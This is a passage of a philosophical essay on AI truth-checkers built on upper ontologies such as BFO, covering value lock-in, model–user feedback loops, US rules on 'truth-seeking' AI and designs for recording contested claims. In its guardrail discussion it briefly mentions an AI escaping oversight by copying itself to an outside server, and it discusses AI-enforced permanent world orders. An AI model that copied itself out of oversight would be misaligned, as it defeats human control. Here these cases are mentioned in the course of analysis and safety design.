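Suppose a program keeps its last 1,000 verdicts and selects whichever ontology reproduces the most of them. The present ontology scores 1,000. A revised ontology that changes 40 verdicts scores 960, even if all 40 were wrong, so no revision can outscore the present one. Scoring both ontologies against answers that people have checked independently would solve this problem where such answers exist. There are none for whether objects have temporal parts, so the score would depend on whose opinions went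 into the test.

In practice, the people who maintain upper ontologies revise them fairly often, and the ontologies do not revise themselves. Cyc's builders gave up certainty factors, frames and the single pool of assertions. BFO's developers released new editions in 2015 and 2020, according to the encyclopedia article *Basic Formal Ontology*. *Between Heaven and Earth*, a paper on BFO and its extensions, lists fallibilism among BFO's principles, meaning that its developers accept they may be wrong. The premise about self-judgment is therefore false of these projects, though it would be true of a program that nobody was able or allowed to edit.

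BFO's revisions are less reassuring because they kept the division between lasting things and processes that Grenon and Smith drew two decades ago. The developers may have reconsidered the division and still think it correct, which would be ordinary stability, or they may be keeping it because too much now depends on it. These look the same from outside. Clear evidence of lock-in would be a case where the developers came to doubt the division and kept it anyway, and there doesn't seem to be one.

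### Evidence without a category

The premise about missing categories fits Cappelen and Dever's imagined town, where people die younger from a cause that no existing category covers. But a doctor there could phone whoever maintains the ontology and describe the problem in English, so the premise holds only if formulas are the only way to communicate with the system. Even then, if a program rejects 300 reports and the same axiom appears in every contradiction, a maintainer who reads the log has a good idea where to look, as Schulz and colleagues did with SUMO.

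An ontology's existing categories are often enough to state a contested philosophical claim. BFO has terms for people and for temporal parts, so a perdurantist can state the claim about Lenat, but the program will reject it. The program also can't use the argument for the claim. Lewis's point about bent and straight bodies is a reason to prefer one set of axioms to another, and a reasoner only works out what follows from the axioms it has. Even a system that accepted every possible observation couldn't use Lewis's point, because it isn't an observation.

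### Who depends on BFO

BFO is the best-documented case of reliance on an upper ontology. More than 650 ontology projects, mainly in biomedicine, defence and industry, have adopted it, according to *Basic Formal Ontology*.

Government bodies have also backed BFO. The research company CUBRC says in *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data* that two councils of American defence and intelligence officials chartered a joint working group on ontologies in April 2023. Gambini (2024), in *Federal agencies adopt resource developed by UB ontologists*, reports that chief data officers agreed in February 2024 to use BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as "baseline standards". The Common Core Ontologies extend BFO with terms for things such as aircraft, sensors and agents.

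The adoption isn't in doubt, but how strongly it binds anyone is less clear. CUBRC writes that the councils "direct the use" of the standards, while slides from a space-systems workshop, GSAW (2024), use the milder word "endorsed". CUBRC developed the Common Core Ontologies and Gambini writes for Smith's university, so both have some interest in making the decision sound firm.

Smith told Gambini that engineers working on the Airbus A380 in 2006 represented holes differently in their design programs, so wires running through the airframe were a few millimetres too short. He said the correction cost 6 billion dollars. An organisation that has paid for a mistake like that will want everyone to use the same categories, and will be reluctant to let some of its contractors switch to a better set.

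However, these agencies rely on BFO to combine databases, and nothing in the accounts of the decision suggests that anyone uses it to decide which statements are true. BFO's history is good evidence that people come to depend on an ontology's categories, but weak evidence that they come to depend on it to judge truth. Depending on the categories could still lead to that, because anyone who later builds a truth-checker for those databases will find the records already sorted into continuants and occurrents.

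### What a switch would cost

Suppose 650 groups share an ontology, and each gains 1 unit of benefit a year from every other group whose records it can combine with its own. A better ontology would be worth an extra 50 units a year to each group. A group that switches alone gains 50 and loses 649, so every group keeps the old ontology, even if none of them believes in it. If they all switched together, each would be 50 units a year better off, which would eventually repay the cost of switching.

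The result depends heavily on how well records can be translated between the ontologies. If translation kept 95% of the value of combining records, the lone group would lose about 32 units by switching and gain 50, so it would switch. If translation kept only half, switching would lose the group about 325 units, so it would stay. OntoCommons left so much untranslated between BFO and DOLCE that 95% may be optimistic for now, though language models should make this kind of work much easier.

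The work of revising an ontology also depends on the kind of change, and weakening a contested axiom nearly always takes less work than reversing it. If BFO's developers dropped the ban on temporal parts, all existing records would remain consistent, and users would lose only the conclusions that depend on the ban. Replacing the ban with its opposite could force many groups to rewrite their definitions.

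Switching can still be possible when it is expensive. Every car and road sign that Sweden added made it more expensive to stop driving on the left, but on 3 September 1967 the whole country switched to driving on the right. The government could order everybody to switch at once, so nobody had to go first. The councils that made BFO a baseline could do the same for its successor. Official adoption therefore makes more people depend on a position, but it also gives somebody the power to change it for all of them.

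### Feedback between models and their users

Reliance can also change what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. The paper predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge.

In the mathematical model, people repeatedly measure an unknown number μ, each time with random error. A single AI system combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. The AI gives each person's report a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight λ₂, where 1 means "as reliable as my own". People treat the announcement as new evidence even though it includes their own measurements, so they count those measurements twice and then report overconfident estimates back to the AI.

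With N agents, of which one is the AI, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old measurement by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂.

If this product is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the shared estimate then has no chance of settling on μ. If the product is 1 or less, the estimate is certain to settle on μ. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after 20 trips the echo of a measurement carries about 45 times its original weight. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and after 20 trips the echo carries about 1.5% of the original weight.

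Two features of the model make these low thresholds less alarming than they look. First, "false" means any value other than exactly μ. Because 100 people's errors partly cancel, the group could end up very close to the truth, though far too confident. Second, the threshold falls as N grows only if the AI keeps giving each person the same weight. If it averages instead, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is just λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a note that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group gets larger.

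The model is too optimistic about contested philosophy in one respect. Below the threshold, everyone reaches the truth because measurements keep arriving. Nobody can measure whether Lenat has temporal parts, so on that question a weaker loop would only preserve more of the opinions people started with.

The team then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy began with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on a topic such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round it consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all the copies' opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The convergence is not very surprising, since the researchers told the copies to consult the authority and update, and gave them no new evidence. It is more interesting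 that opinions ended up near the extremes, because an authority that averaged them would have led the copies to the middle.

The researchers' real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from these conversations in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

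On this measure, diversity in users' messages turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site moved to a newer version of GPT. Over the whole period, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which allowed for who they were and when they wrote, diversity fell on all six versions of the measure after the updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

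Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. More seriously, their measure tracks which subjects come up, not what people believe about them. A thousand users who all write about abortion and disagree completely would look less diverse than a thousand who write about different subjects and agree on everything. The study makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that anyone's false beliefs became harder to change.

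A hand-written ontology learns nothing from its users, so λ₁ and the product are both zero and there is initially no such loop. But people who learn from its answers may later maintain it or write the text that trains the next language model. Lenat and Marcus suggested training language models on sentences produced by Cyc, which would be a more direct route. The builders' position would then return with apparent support from a model, its users and the ontology.

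### How long a position could last

No one has been able to enforce a position forever, partly because people die. "AGI and Lock-In" (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, could remove this limit. It concludes that an institution with such AI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

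Their argument begins with storage. Computers can keep several copies of a file and repair any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose a computer keeps eleven copies of one bit, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming wrong during a year, and repairs them at the end of each year. The majority will be wrong about once in 2.3 billion years. Adding two more copies makes this error about 27 times rarer. A long document needs more copies than a single bit, but not many more.

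A text still needs someone to apply it, and past regimes drifted because leaders grew old, successors had their own ideas and officials disobeyed. AI systems need not age, and an institution could copy them exactly and compare the copies to catch changes in their values. For unforeseen cases, it could consult a stored digital mind that understood what the founders meant, restarting it from the same original state each time. The institution would also have to be strong enough that no rival could overthrow it. Riedel's own definition, quoted in *What is lock-in*, includes a similar condition, an AI-run world order with one highest decision-maker whose values never change.

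Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this would be feasible. It requires AI systems with goals that their builders can set reliably, and a concentration of power that many people would resist. Those are demanding conditions, but the reasoning about storage and copying seems sound.

Error correction protects whatever was in the original file. If the founders wrote that only mammals can suffer, the eleven copies would preserve that claim as faithfully as anything else. A stored mind that heard a good argument that crabs can suffer might change its view, but restarting it would erase the change. The founders could instead preserve a procedure for revising their views, and error correction would protect that too. People also disagree about whether to settle such questions before building advanced AI.

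### Bodies that judge truth

An institution that decides what AI systems may say can do harm even if it doesn't last very long. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed official standards of truth for AI and warned at length about how they could go wrong. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. One kind of body would certify systems before release, and another would rule on complaints afterwards.

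They preferred this to a standard of honesty, under which a system must say only what it believes. A developer could satisfy an honesty test with a system that had come to believe convenient falsehoods. Truthful AI systems could also broker deals, help expose fraud and give people good reason to trust what they read.

Lock-in is one of their main concerns. In their example, politicians appoint sympathetic judges to a body that rules on what is true. Later judges follow the early rulings as precedent, or use AI systems that the same body has certified as truthful. The early mistakes may then last a long time, even though nobody is still trying to defend them. The program that scores revisions against its own past verdicts has the same fault.

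Judges face a related problem if an AI system comes to understand a subject better than they do. When it makes a claim they cannot verify, they must either penalise the system, and perhaps lose a discovery, or accept the claim on trust.

As protections, Evans and colleagues suggest that judges base rulings on evidence rather than precedent, mark many of them as provisional and keep re-examining them. They would also let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, even that the Earth is flat. On questions that divide reasonable people, judges would penalise only overconfidence. They would count "God is exactly 72% likely to exist" as overconfident, despite the percentage, if it were stated as the last word on all the evidence. An unqualified claim that no object has temporal parts would probably fail that standard too, so such judges could find fault with a truth-checker built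 on BFO.

They also consider having several bodies instead of one. If each has an independent 10% chance of capture by some interest group, the chance that at least one of five is captured is about 41%, but the chance that a majority is captured is below 1%. Several bodies are therefore much safer than one if developers need approval from a majority, but more dangerous if developers can pick any one of them. The calculation fails if a single government can pressure all five at once.

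### An American order on truth-seeking models

The United States government has since adopted a standard of truth for the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

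The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) an ideological dogma and associates it with concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its ideological judgments, for example by publishing the standing instructions it gives the model.

The White House budget office (OMB) then issued instructions that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. It exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

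The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated both principles and let the government test models against its own benchmarks without disclosing them. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a later version.

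*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. GSA plans formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

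The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo of 20 October that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, and gave them contract templates for enforcing the principles.

Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. A government that pays for information should want it to be accurate, and the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. The rules cover only federal purchases. They also require model outputs to indicate uncertainty, which most critics of rigid truth-checking want too. Developers already take positions that nobody voted for, and disclosure would at least let buyers see them.

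Opponents object that the order takes a side by deciding which views count as dogma. "Systemic racism", for instance, covers both measurable claims, such as that employers call back equally qualified applicants at different rates, and disputed interpretations of the results. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the whole subject. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) reported that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots, and compared it to China's approach. Supporters can reply that a model that accurately reports a hiring study does what the truth-seeking principle requires. The order's text supports that reply, but vendors also have to guess how officials will apply it, and a later president could use the same structure with a different list of dogmas.

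The neutrality principle also covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left after training on factual statements, although nobody intended this. Such a lean wouldn't breach the order's ban, but it could show up in the government's tests for bias, and officials would then have to decide whether to treat it as an error.

None of this is legally locked in. Any president can revoke the order, OMB's instructions have an expiry date, and GSA rewrote its clause within eight months after companies complained. But the effects on the models could outlast the rules. A vendor that complies by adding standing instructions for federal customers can easily delete them. If it retrains its main model instead, every customer gets the retrained model, and revoking the order won't reverse the training.

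## Recording contested claims without deciding them

If a system never stores a verdict on temporal parts, nobody will have to remove one later. An AI system can store a contested claim, and even reason about it, without first marking it true or false. It can attribute the claim to whoever made it, keep rival ontologies side by side, or use more informative verdicts than "true" and "false".

The sentences "a person has temporal parts" and "torture is wrong" make a good test of these designs. Philosophers disagree about whether the first is true. Hardly anyone rejects the second, but philosophers disagree about what kind of sentence it is. Non-cognitivists hold that it expresses an attitude, much as "boo to torture!" would, and so is neither true nor false. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, about a fifth of philosophers accepted or leaned towards that view of moral judgments.

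### Storing who said what

The attribution design is part of Scientist AI, a system planned at LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The system would estimate how probable statements are, without goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes its guiding principle from scientific theories, which are meant to describe what is rather than prescribe what ought to be. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline in three stages.

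In the first stage, a program turns source texts into two kinds of records. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, and where and when. Most text is recorded as communication acts. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treats even the claims in scientific papers this way. One example from Bengio and colleagues is a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true because the society did state this.

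In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns from these records to estimate the probability of one statement given others. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could account for the records. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, training is a search for the combination of underlying facts that best explains both the verified facts and what people said. The claim that the Earth is accelerating upward would get a negligible probability because it fits so badly with everything else.

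In the third stage, ordinary code decides whether to release the Predictor's answer.

The test sentences cause no trouble in the first stage. The system can store that David Lewis argued for temporal parts in 1986 and that Judith Jarvis Thomson argued against them in 1983. Both records are true and don't contradict each other. The system can just as easily store "a campaigner said that torture is wrong".

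### Does the sorting assume a philosophy?

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their method is not neutral, because the program can't process "torture is wrong" without assuming either that the sentence has a definite truth-value or that it has none.

They reply that the program can avoid the question, because everyone agrees that "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is definitely true or false. They handle "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" in the same way. The first makes no claim, and the second expresses a preference, though it looks like a claim about the world. Neither causes a problem once the program records who said it.

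The reply succeeds for communication acts. A moral realist and a non-cognitivist can accept the same transcript, just as both sides in a trial can accept that a witness said the car was blue. But the reply doesn't cover factual records. The system stores proven theorems as facts, so it would store "there is a prime number between 10 and 12" as true, and a nominalist denies that numbers exist. An engineer could fix this by storing only that the theorem follows from certain axioms.

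### A truth-value for every assertion

A system that stored only transcripts could predict what people will say but not whether they are right. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "x is true" among its hidden statements whenever a record shows that someone asserted x. Every statement in the system is a variable with the value 0 or 1. Once the system processes the campaigner's remark, it has a variable for "torture is wrong", so it cannot represent the non-cognitivist's view that the sentence is neither true nor false.

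The engineers could group "torture is wrong" with "Red is the best color", as a sentence that only looks like a claim, and give it no variable. They would then be siding with the non-cognitivist. Attribution was supposed to avoid this decision, but they still have to classify the sentence either as a claim or as something that only looks like one.

A small change that would help is to give the system one variable for "it is true that torture is wrong" and another for "it is false that torture is wrong", and allow both to be 0. If the system gave an 80% probability to "torture is wrong" having a truth-value, and 95% to its being true if it has one, it would report 76% true, 4% false and 20% neither, so non-cognitivism would at least get a share of the probability.

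"A person has temporal parts" is easier to fit into a 0-or-1 variable, but it is hard to see where a sensible probability would come from. Bayes' rule gives the odds of x after seeing the records D:

odds after = odds before × P(D | x) / P(D | not x).

Any result of measuring Lenat is equally likely whether or not he has temporal parts, so measurements don't change the odds that he has them. An estimate of those odds can therefore rest only on the starting odds and the testimony of philosophers.

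Bengio and colleagues suggest setting the starting odds so that a theory's probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. If one account of persistence takes ten bits more to write down than its rival, it starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the language. Perdurantism takes fewer bits to state in a language with a basic word for "temporal part" than in one without it, so whoever chooses the language influences the answer.

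Testimony can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose the system has records of 100 philosophers, of whom 55 accept temporal parts and 45 reject them, and it assumes that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The odds are then multiplied by

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵⁵⁻⁴⁵ = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58,

and a system that started at 50% ends at 98%. If it assumes that philosophers are right only half the time on this question, it stays at 50%. Philosophers read one another, so their opinions are far from independent, and a realistic model would move much less. But nobody has an answer key from which to work out how reliable they are.

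There is far more testimony about torture. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be the best explanation of most assertions, because states of the world generally cause people's beliefs. That is reasonable for claims about rain, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral judgments are different, because a person's upbringing and psychology explain why they judge an act wrong, whether or not it is wrong. If he was right, a billion people saying torture is wrong is no evidence that it is. A system that counted it as evidence would give the answer most people want today. It might have given the opposite answer with equal confidence if it had been trained only on legal texts from sixteenth-century Europe, where many courts used torture to obtain confessions.

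Bengio and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They write that even if moral claims have definite truth-values, the system has no guarantee of converging on the moral truth, and that their argument for its accuracy covers only determinate claims. One such claim is "given this starting point and these records, the probability that torture is wrong exceeds 90%". This is a mathematical claim, so it is true or false whether or not there are moral truths. A system could be entirely accurate about it, and a user who took the 90% for a discovery about torture would still be misreading it.

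### Safety checks that depend on "harm"

The code that releases answers includes a guardrail. For each answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of a harmful event H, compared with withholding it. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 1% to 2%, the increase is

ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70,

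and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

The designers define H. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make and don't try to settle it. In one of their examples, H is the event that the system escapes human oversight, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. Whether a copy exists on that server is not an ethical question, so limiting the guarantee to determinate claims loses little here. Designers could also stop the system from helping with torture by defining H as "an official deliberately inflicts severe pain on a detainee". The word "severe" is vague, but the Predictor can count uncertainty about its meaning as part of the risk. The system would not need a variable for "torture is wrong".

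Defining H can still mean deciding a contested question. Suppose H includes serious suffering in any creature capable of it, and the Predictor gives a 30% probability that crabs can suffer. A plan that would certainly cause crabs serious suffering if they can suffer raises the probability of H from 1% to about 31%, an increase of 3.8 in log-odds, so the guardrail blocks the plan. If H covers only human beings, the same plan does not raise the probability of H. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor whose answers raise the odds of H too far despite the guardrail. The theorem applies equally to both definitions, so it does not protect against a definition that leaves out crabs.

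This is still better than an axiom about crabs deep inside an ontology, because H is one explicit statement that people can read, argue about and change. The guardrail also depends on it being safer to withhold an answer than to give one, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, isn't always true. A doctor with a dying patient may be worse off with no answer than with a risky one.

### Several ontologies side by side

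A truth-checker could also contain several ontologies, as Cyc did with its microtheories and as ontological pluralists recommend for exchanging data. Each ontology would have its own labelled context, and translation rules would link the contexts. The program would translate a sentence into every context, run the consistency check in each and return a list of results.

The list would show that BFO contradicts "a person has temporal parts", a perdurantist ontology entails it, and an ontology with no axiom on the matter leaves it undetermined. But every context can give the same answer for "Lenat weighed 80 kg in June 1990" once the program has translated the sentence correctly.

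One way to summarise such a list is to accept a sentence if every context entails it, reject it if every context contradicts it, and otherwise report the split. Philosophers have a similar rule for vague words, called *supervaluation*, under which a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. This rule makes "Either people have temporal parts or they don't" true without making either half true.

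Unanimity becomes harder to reach as contexts are added, even on true sentences. If there are 20 contexts, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing to accept a given true sentence because of a gap or mistake, all 20 will accept it only 36% of the time. A single eccentric ontology could also block sentences that all the others accept, as a flat-Earth context could with sentences needed for navigation, so somebody has to decide which ontologies to admit.

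For "torture is wrong", the contexts could be moral theories. In a utilitarian context, whether an act is wrong depends on its effects on well-being, and in a Kantian one, certain ways of treating people are wrong whatever the benefits. Nearly all actual torture is wrong in both contexts, for different reasons, but the answers may differ when torturing one person would save a city.

Non-cognitivism is harder to include, because on that view there is no statement to check. Non-cognitivists reject translating "torture is wrong" as "the speaker disapproves of torture", since expressing disapproval is not the same as reporting it. The translation also loses the disagreement. If Maria says that torture is wrong and Tom says that it isn't, they contradict each other, but "Maria disapproves of torture" and "Tom doesn't disapprove of torture" can both be true.

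Bengio and colleagues mention that theories with overlapping claims, such as physics and chemistry, can coexist in one model of the world. Such theories are easier to combine than conflicting ones, because a chemist's description of a reaction doesn't contradict a physicist's.

Keeping contexts apart works well until somebody has to act on the answer. Suppose a gallery insures a clay statue against destruction, and a leaking roof softens it into a lump. A program that uses both BFO and DOLCE can record that the insured object survived under BFO's axioms and ceased to exist under DOLCE's, but the insurer still has to pay or refuse the claim. A rule that DOLCE always governs insurance claims would settle the dispute over statues in every claim that depended on it.

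In practice, the insurer would read the policy. Contracts and laws often define their terms, and a court will apply those definitions without asking what a statue really is. So it makes sense to choose a context by its purpose when the people involved have already agreed on that purpose. This doesn't help an AI system asked to assist an interrogation that might save the city. The utilitarian context may require the system to help, the Kantian one forbids it, and refusing is also an action. A rule for choosing between them would itself be a moral position, and the system needs more than a list of contexts to decide how to act under such uncertainty.

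### Verifying and refuting separately

A program can ask a language model whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it, instead of asking whether the statement is true. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines the two answers into a pair. The program asks each question several times, takes the majority answer, and stores the pair so that the verdict can't change partway through a proof. The approach builds on 1977 work by the logician Nuel Belnap, who described how a computer could reason when its sources conflict or provide no information.

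In an extended version of the paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. One set came from GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and the other from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual ones. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, along with a smaller model from each family. The larger models' verdicts were distributed as follows:

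| Can verify? | Can refute? | What the pair indicates | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Support for the statement | 21% | 23% |
| No | Yes | Evidence against it | 38% | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence | 30% | 31% |
| No | No | No decisive evidence | 11% | 11% |

The method treats the first two outcomes as definite and abstains on the others. When the larger models gave a definite verdict, they scored 0.70 on GPQA and 0.74 on SimpleQA, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance on correct and wrong answers. They scored 0.63 and 0.66 when asked a single true-or-false question about every item. The smaller models gained about 0.05 on each set. However, the larger models gave a definite verdict on less than 60% of the items, and the smaller ones on about half. The method also used about twice as much text and took nearly three times as long.

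If we treat the SimpleQA scores as rough accuracies, the larger models with two-part verdicts would settle about 43% of the items correctly, get 15% wrong and leave 42% open. With single verdicts, they would get 66% right and 34% wrong. A hospital might prefer fewer errors, while a quiz team might prefer more correct answers. The comparison doesn't show that asking two questions is the best way to abstain, because the single-verdict models weren't allowed to skip the items they were least sure of. Newer models have since replaced these and would probably score higher by either method.

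These results suggest that the third outcome, "both", often reflects the model rather than a dispute over the claim. In a breakdown of the SimpleQA results by topic, Allen and colleagues found that the GPT models could both verify and refute 59% of the items, against about 20% for the Claude models. The Claude models returned "neither" for 30%, and the GPT models almost never did. Across all the models, conflict was most common for video games, at 64%, and least common for history, at 36%, although history is surely the more disputed subject.

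A verdict of "neither" is ambiguous too. In one example, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. It had the relevant facts, including that Indigenous and Norse people had arrived earlier, but the sentence leaves out whose discovery it means. Someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell whether the sentence was unclear or the model lacked the facts.

The experiments didn't include the two test sentences. For "a person has temporal parts", a model that counted Lewis's argument as verification and Thomson's as refutation would return "both", and a model that required proof would return "neither". Either answer is better than "false". For "torture is wrong", most models would probably return "verified" and "cannot refute", the same pair as for "Valium is a sedative", which would again leave out the non-cognitivist's view.

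The method does have a value, "undefined", that might suit non-cognitivists. The program records it when a model fails to give a usable answer, but no model failed to do so in these experiments. In the 1930s, the logician Dmitri Bochvar used a value that behaves in the same way to mark meaningless sentences. An engineer could use "undefined" for sentences that are neither true nor false, but would first have to decide which sentences those are.

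### Why a contradiction no longer spreads

The pairs go into a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every other statement. This blocks the two-step proof in which a classical program infers "the storm moved or the moon is cheese" from "the storm moved", then uses "the storm did not move" to conclude "the moon is cheese".

Suppose a model can both verify and refute "the storm moved", so its pair is (yes, yes), while the pair for "the moon is cheese" is (no, yes). The logic calculates the other pairs from these:

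- Negation swaps the two answers, so "the storm did not move" is also (yes, yes).
- An "or" statement is verified if either half is verified, and refuted only if both halves are refuted. "The storm moved or the moon is cheese" is therefore (yes, yes).

An argument is valid in this logic only if the conclusion is verified whenever all the premises are. Here both premises are verified and "the moon is cheese" isn't, so the last step is invalid. The specific logic Allen and colleagues use, Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, also blocks the first step. There, an "or" statement with an undefined half is undefined, so "the storm moved" doesn't guarantee "the storm moved or the moon is cheese".

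The logic also invalidates a useful pattern of argument. A doctor who knows that a patient has type 1 or type 2 diabetes, and then rules out type 1, concludes that it is type 2. The logic doesn't guarantee this conclusion, because "the patient has type 1" might be both verified and refuted. An engineer who wants the inference has to add the assumption that the evidence about type 1 doesn't conflict.

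Allen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a knowledge base about medicines. They entered 28 rules and 200 facts, and deliberately made some of the rules false, including one that benzodiazepines such as Valium are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, and GPT-4o tried to verify and refute each one. The results included 92 contradictions between the rules and the model, with one for each of the 25 opioids that a rule had classed as non-addictive. The 940 statements remained satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values fits them all, but the logic guarantees this by permitting a statement to be both verified and refuted. The contradictions were more useful because they pointed to the false rules, although rules planted by the researchers may be easier to catch than real mistakes.

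The same arrangement would treat an ontology's contested axioms more fairly than Monti and colleagues' loop, in which the ontology overrides the language model. If BFO's axioms imply that Lenat has no temporal parts and the model can refute that, the program records the conflict and continues to use everything else. This works only if the model will contradict the ontology. Allen and colleagues prove that their reasoner derives exactly the conclusions that follow in this logic, whatever verdicts the model supplies, but the verdicts may still be wrong.

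### The regress objection

A critic can reply that each of these designs has contested commitments too. Scientist AI assumes that each assertion is true or false. A checker with several ontologies assumes that its translations preserve what matters and that its builders admitted the right ontologies. Two-part verdicts require giving up an inference that most people accept. The builders could again use attribution, storing "Bengio and colleagues assume that each assertion is true or false", but that record assumes that there are speakers and assertions. Attributing those assumptions to someone requires another record that makes the same assumptions, and so on without end.

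The critic is right that no design is neutral, but the choice between designs still matters because some commitments are more doubtful than others. If one set of axioms entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose BFO's axioms other than its ban on temporal parts have a 90% chance of all being true, and the ban has a 50% chance of being true if they are. The full set then has a 45% chance of being true, and dropping the ban raises that to 90%.

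Paraconsistent logic is weaker in a similar way. Classical logicians can accept every step it permits and object only that it leaves some out. Its users don't have to believe that a storm can both move and not move, because Belnap's values record what a computer's sources have told it, and sources can contradict each other.

Attribution needs a different defence, because "Lewis argued that people have temporal parts" doesn't follow from people having them. Both sides accept the attribution, and anyone who doubts it can check his book. A few metaphysicians deny that books, strictly speaking, exist, but even they can say that there are particles arranged as a book with those words in it. The regress can stop at a record that all the parties accept, and builders can add another layer if someone raises a serious objection.

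Weaker commitments support fewer conclusions. A program that stores only what the gallery owner and the insurer each said about the softened statue makes no mistake about what statues are, but its records aren't yet enough to decide whether the insurer should pay.

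## Acting when philosophical questions are unsettled

The insurer can usually settle the claim for the softened statue by reading the policy, but AI systems also make decisions for which no such document exists.

Suppose a seafood company asks an AI system to plan how its plant will kill crabs. Stunning the crabs with electricity before killing them costs slightly more per crate than boiling them alive. Whether stunning is worth the extra money depends on whether a crab's suffering matters morally. The system can record that people disagree about this, but its plan has to either include stunning or leave it out.

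### Expected value across theories

One approach is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. A farmer who expects frost with a probability of 30% compares the cost of covering the crop with 30% of the loss from frost. Similarly, a system can give each moral theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and average the values that an act has on the different theories:

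EV(a) = Σ cᵢ · Vᵢ(a),

where cᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and Vᵢ(a) is the value of act *a* on that theory.

Suppose the system has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which crab suffering matters and 0.7 in a theory on which only human interests do. On both theories, the cost of stunning counts as −1 per crate.

| Plan | Crabs matter (0.3) | Only humans matter (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
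| Boil without stunning | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Stun first | −1 | −1 | −1 |

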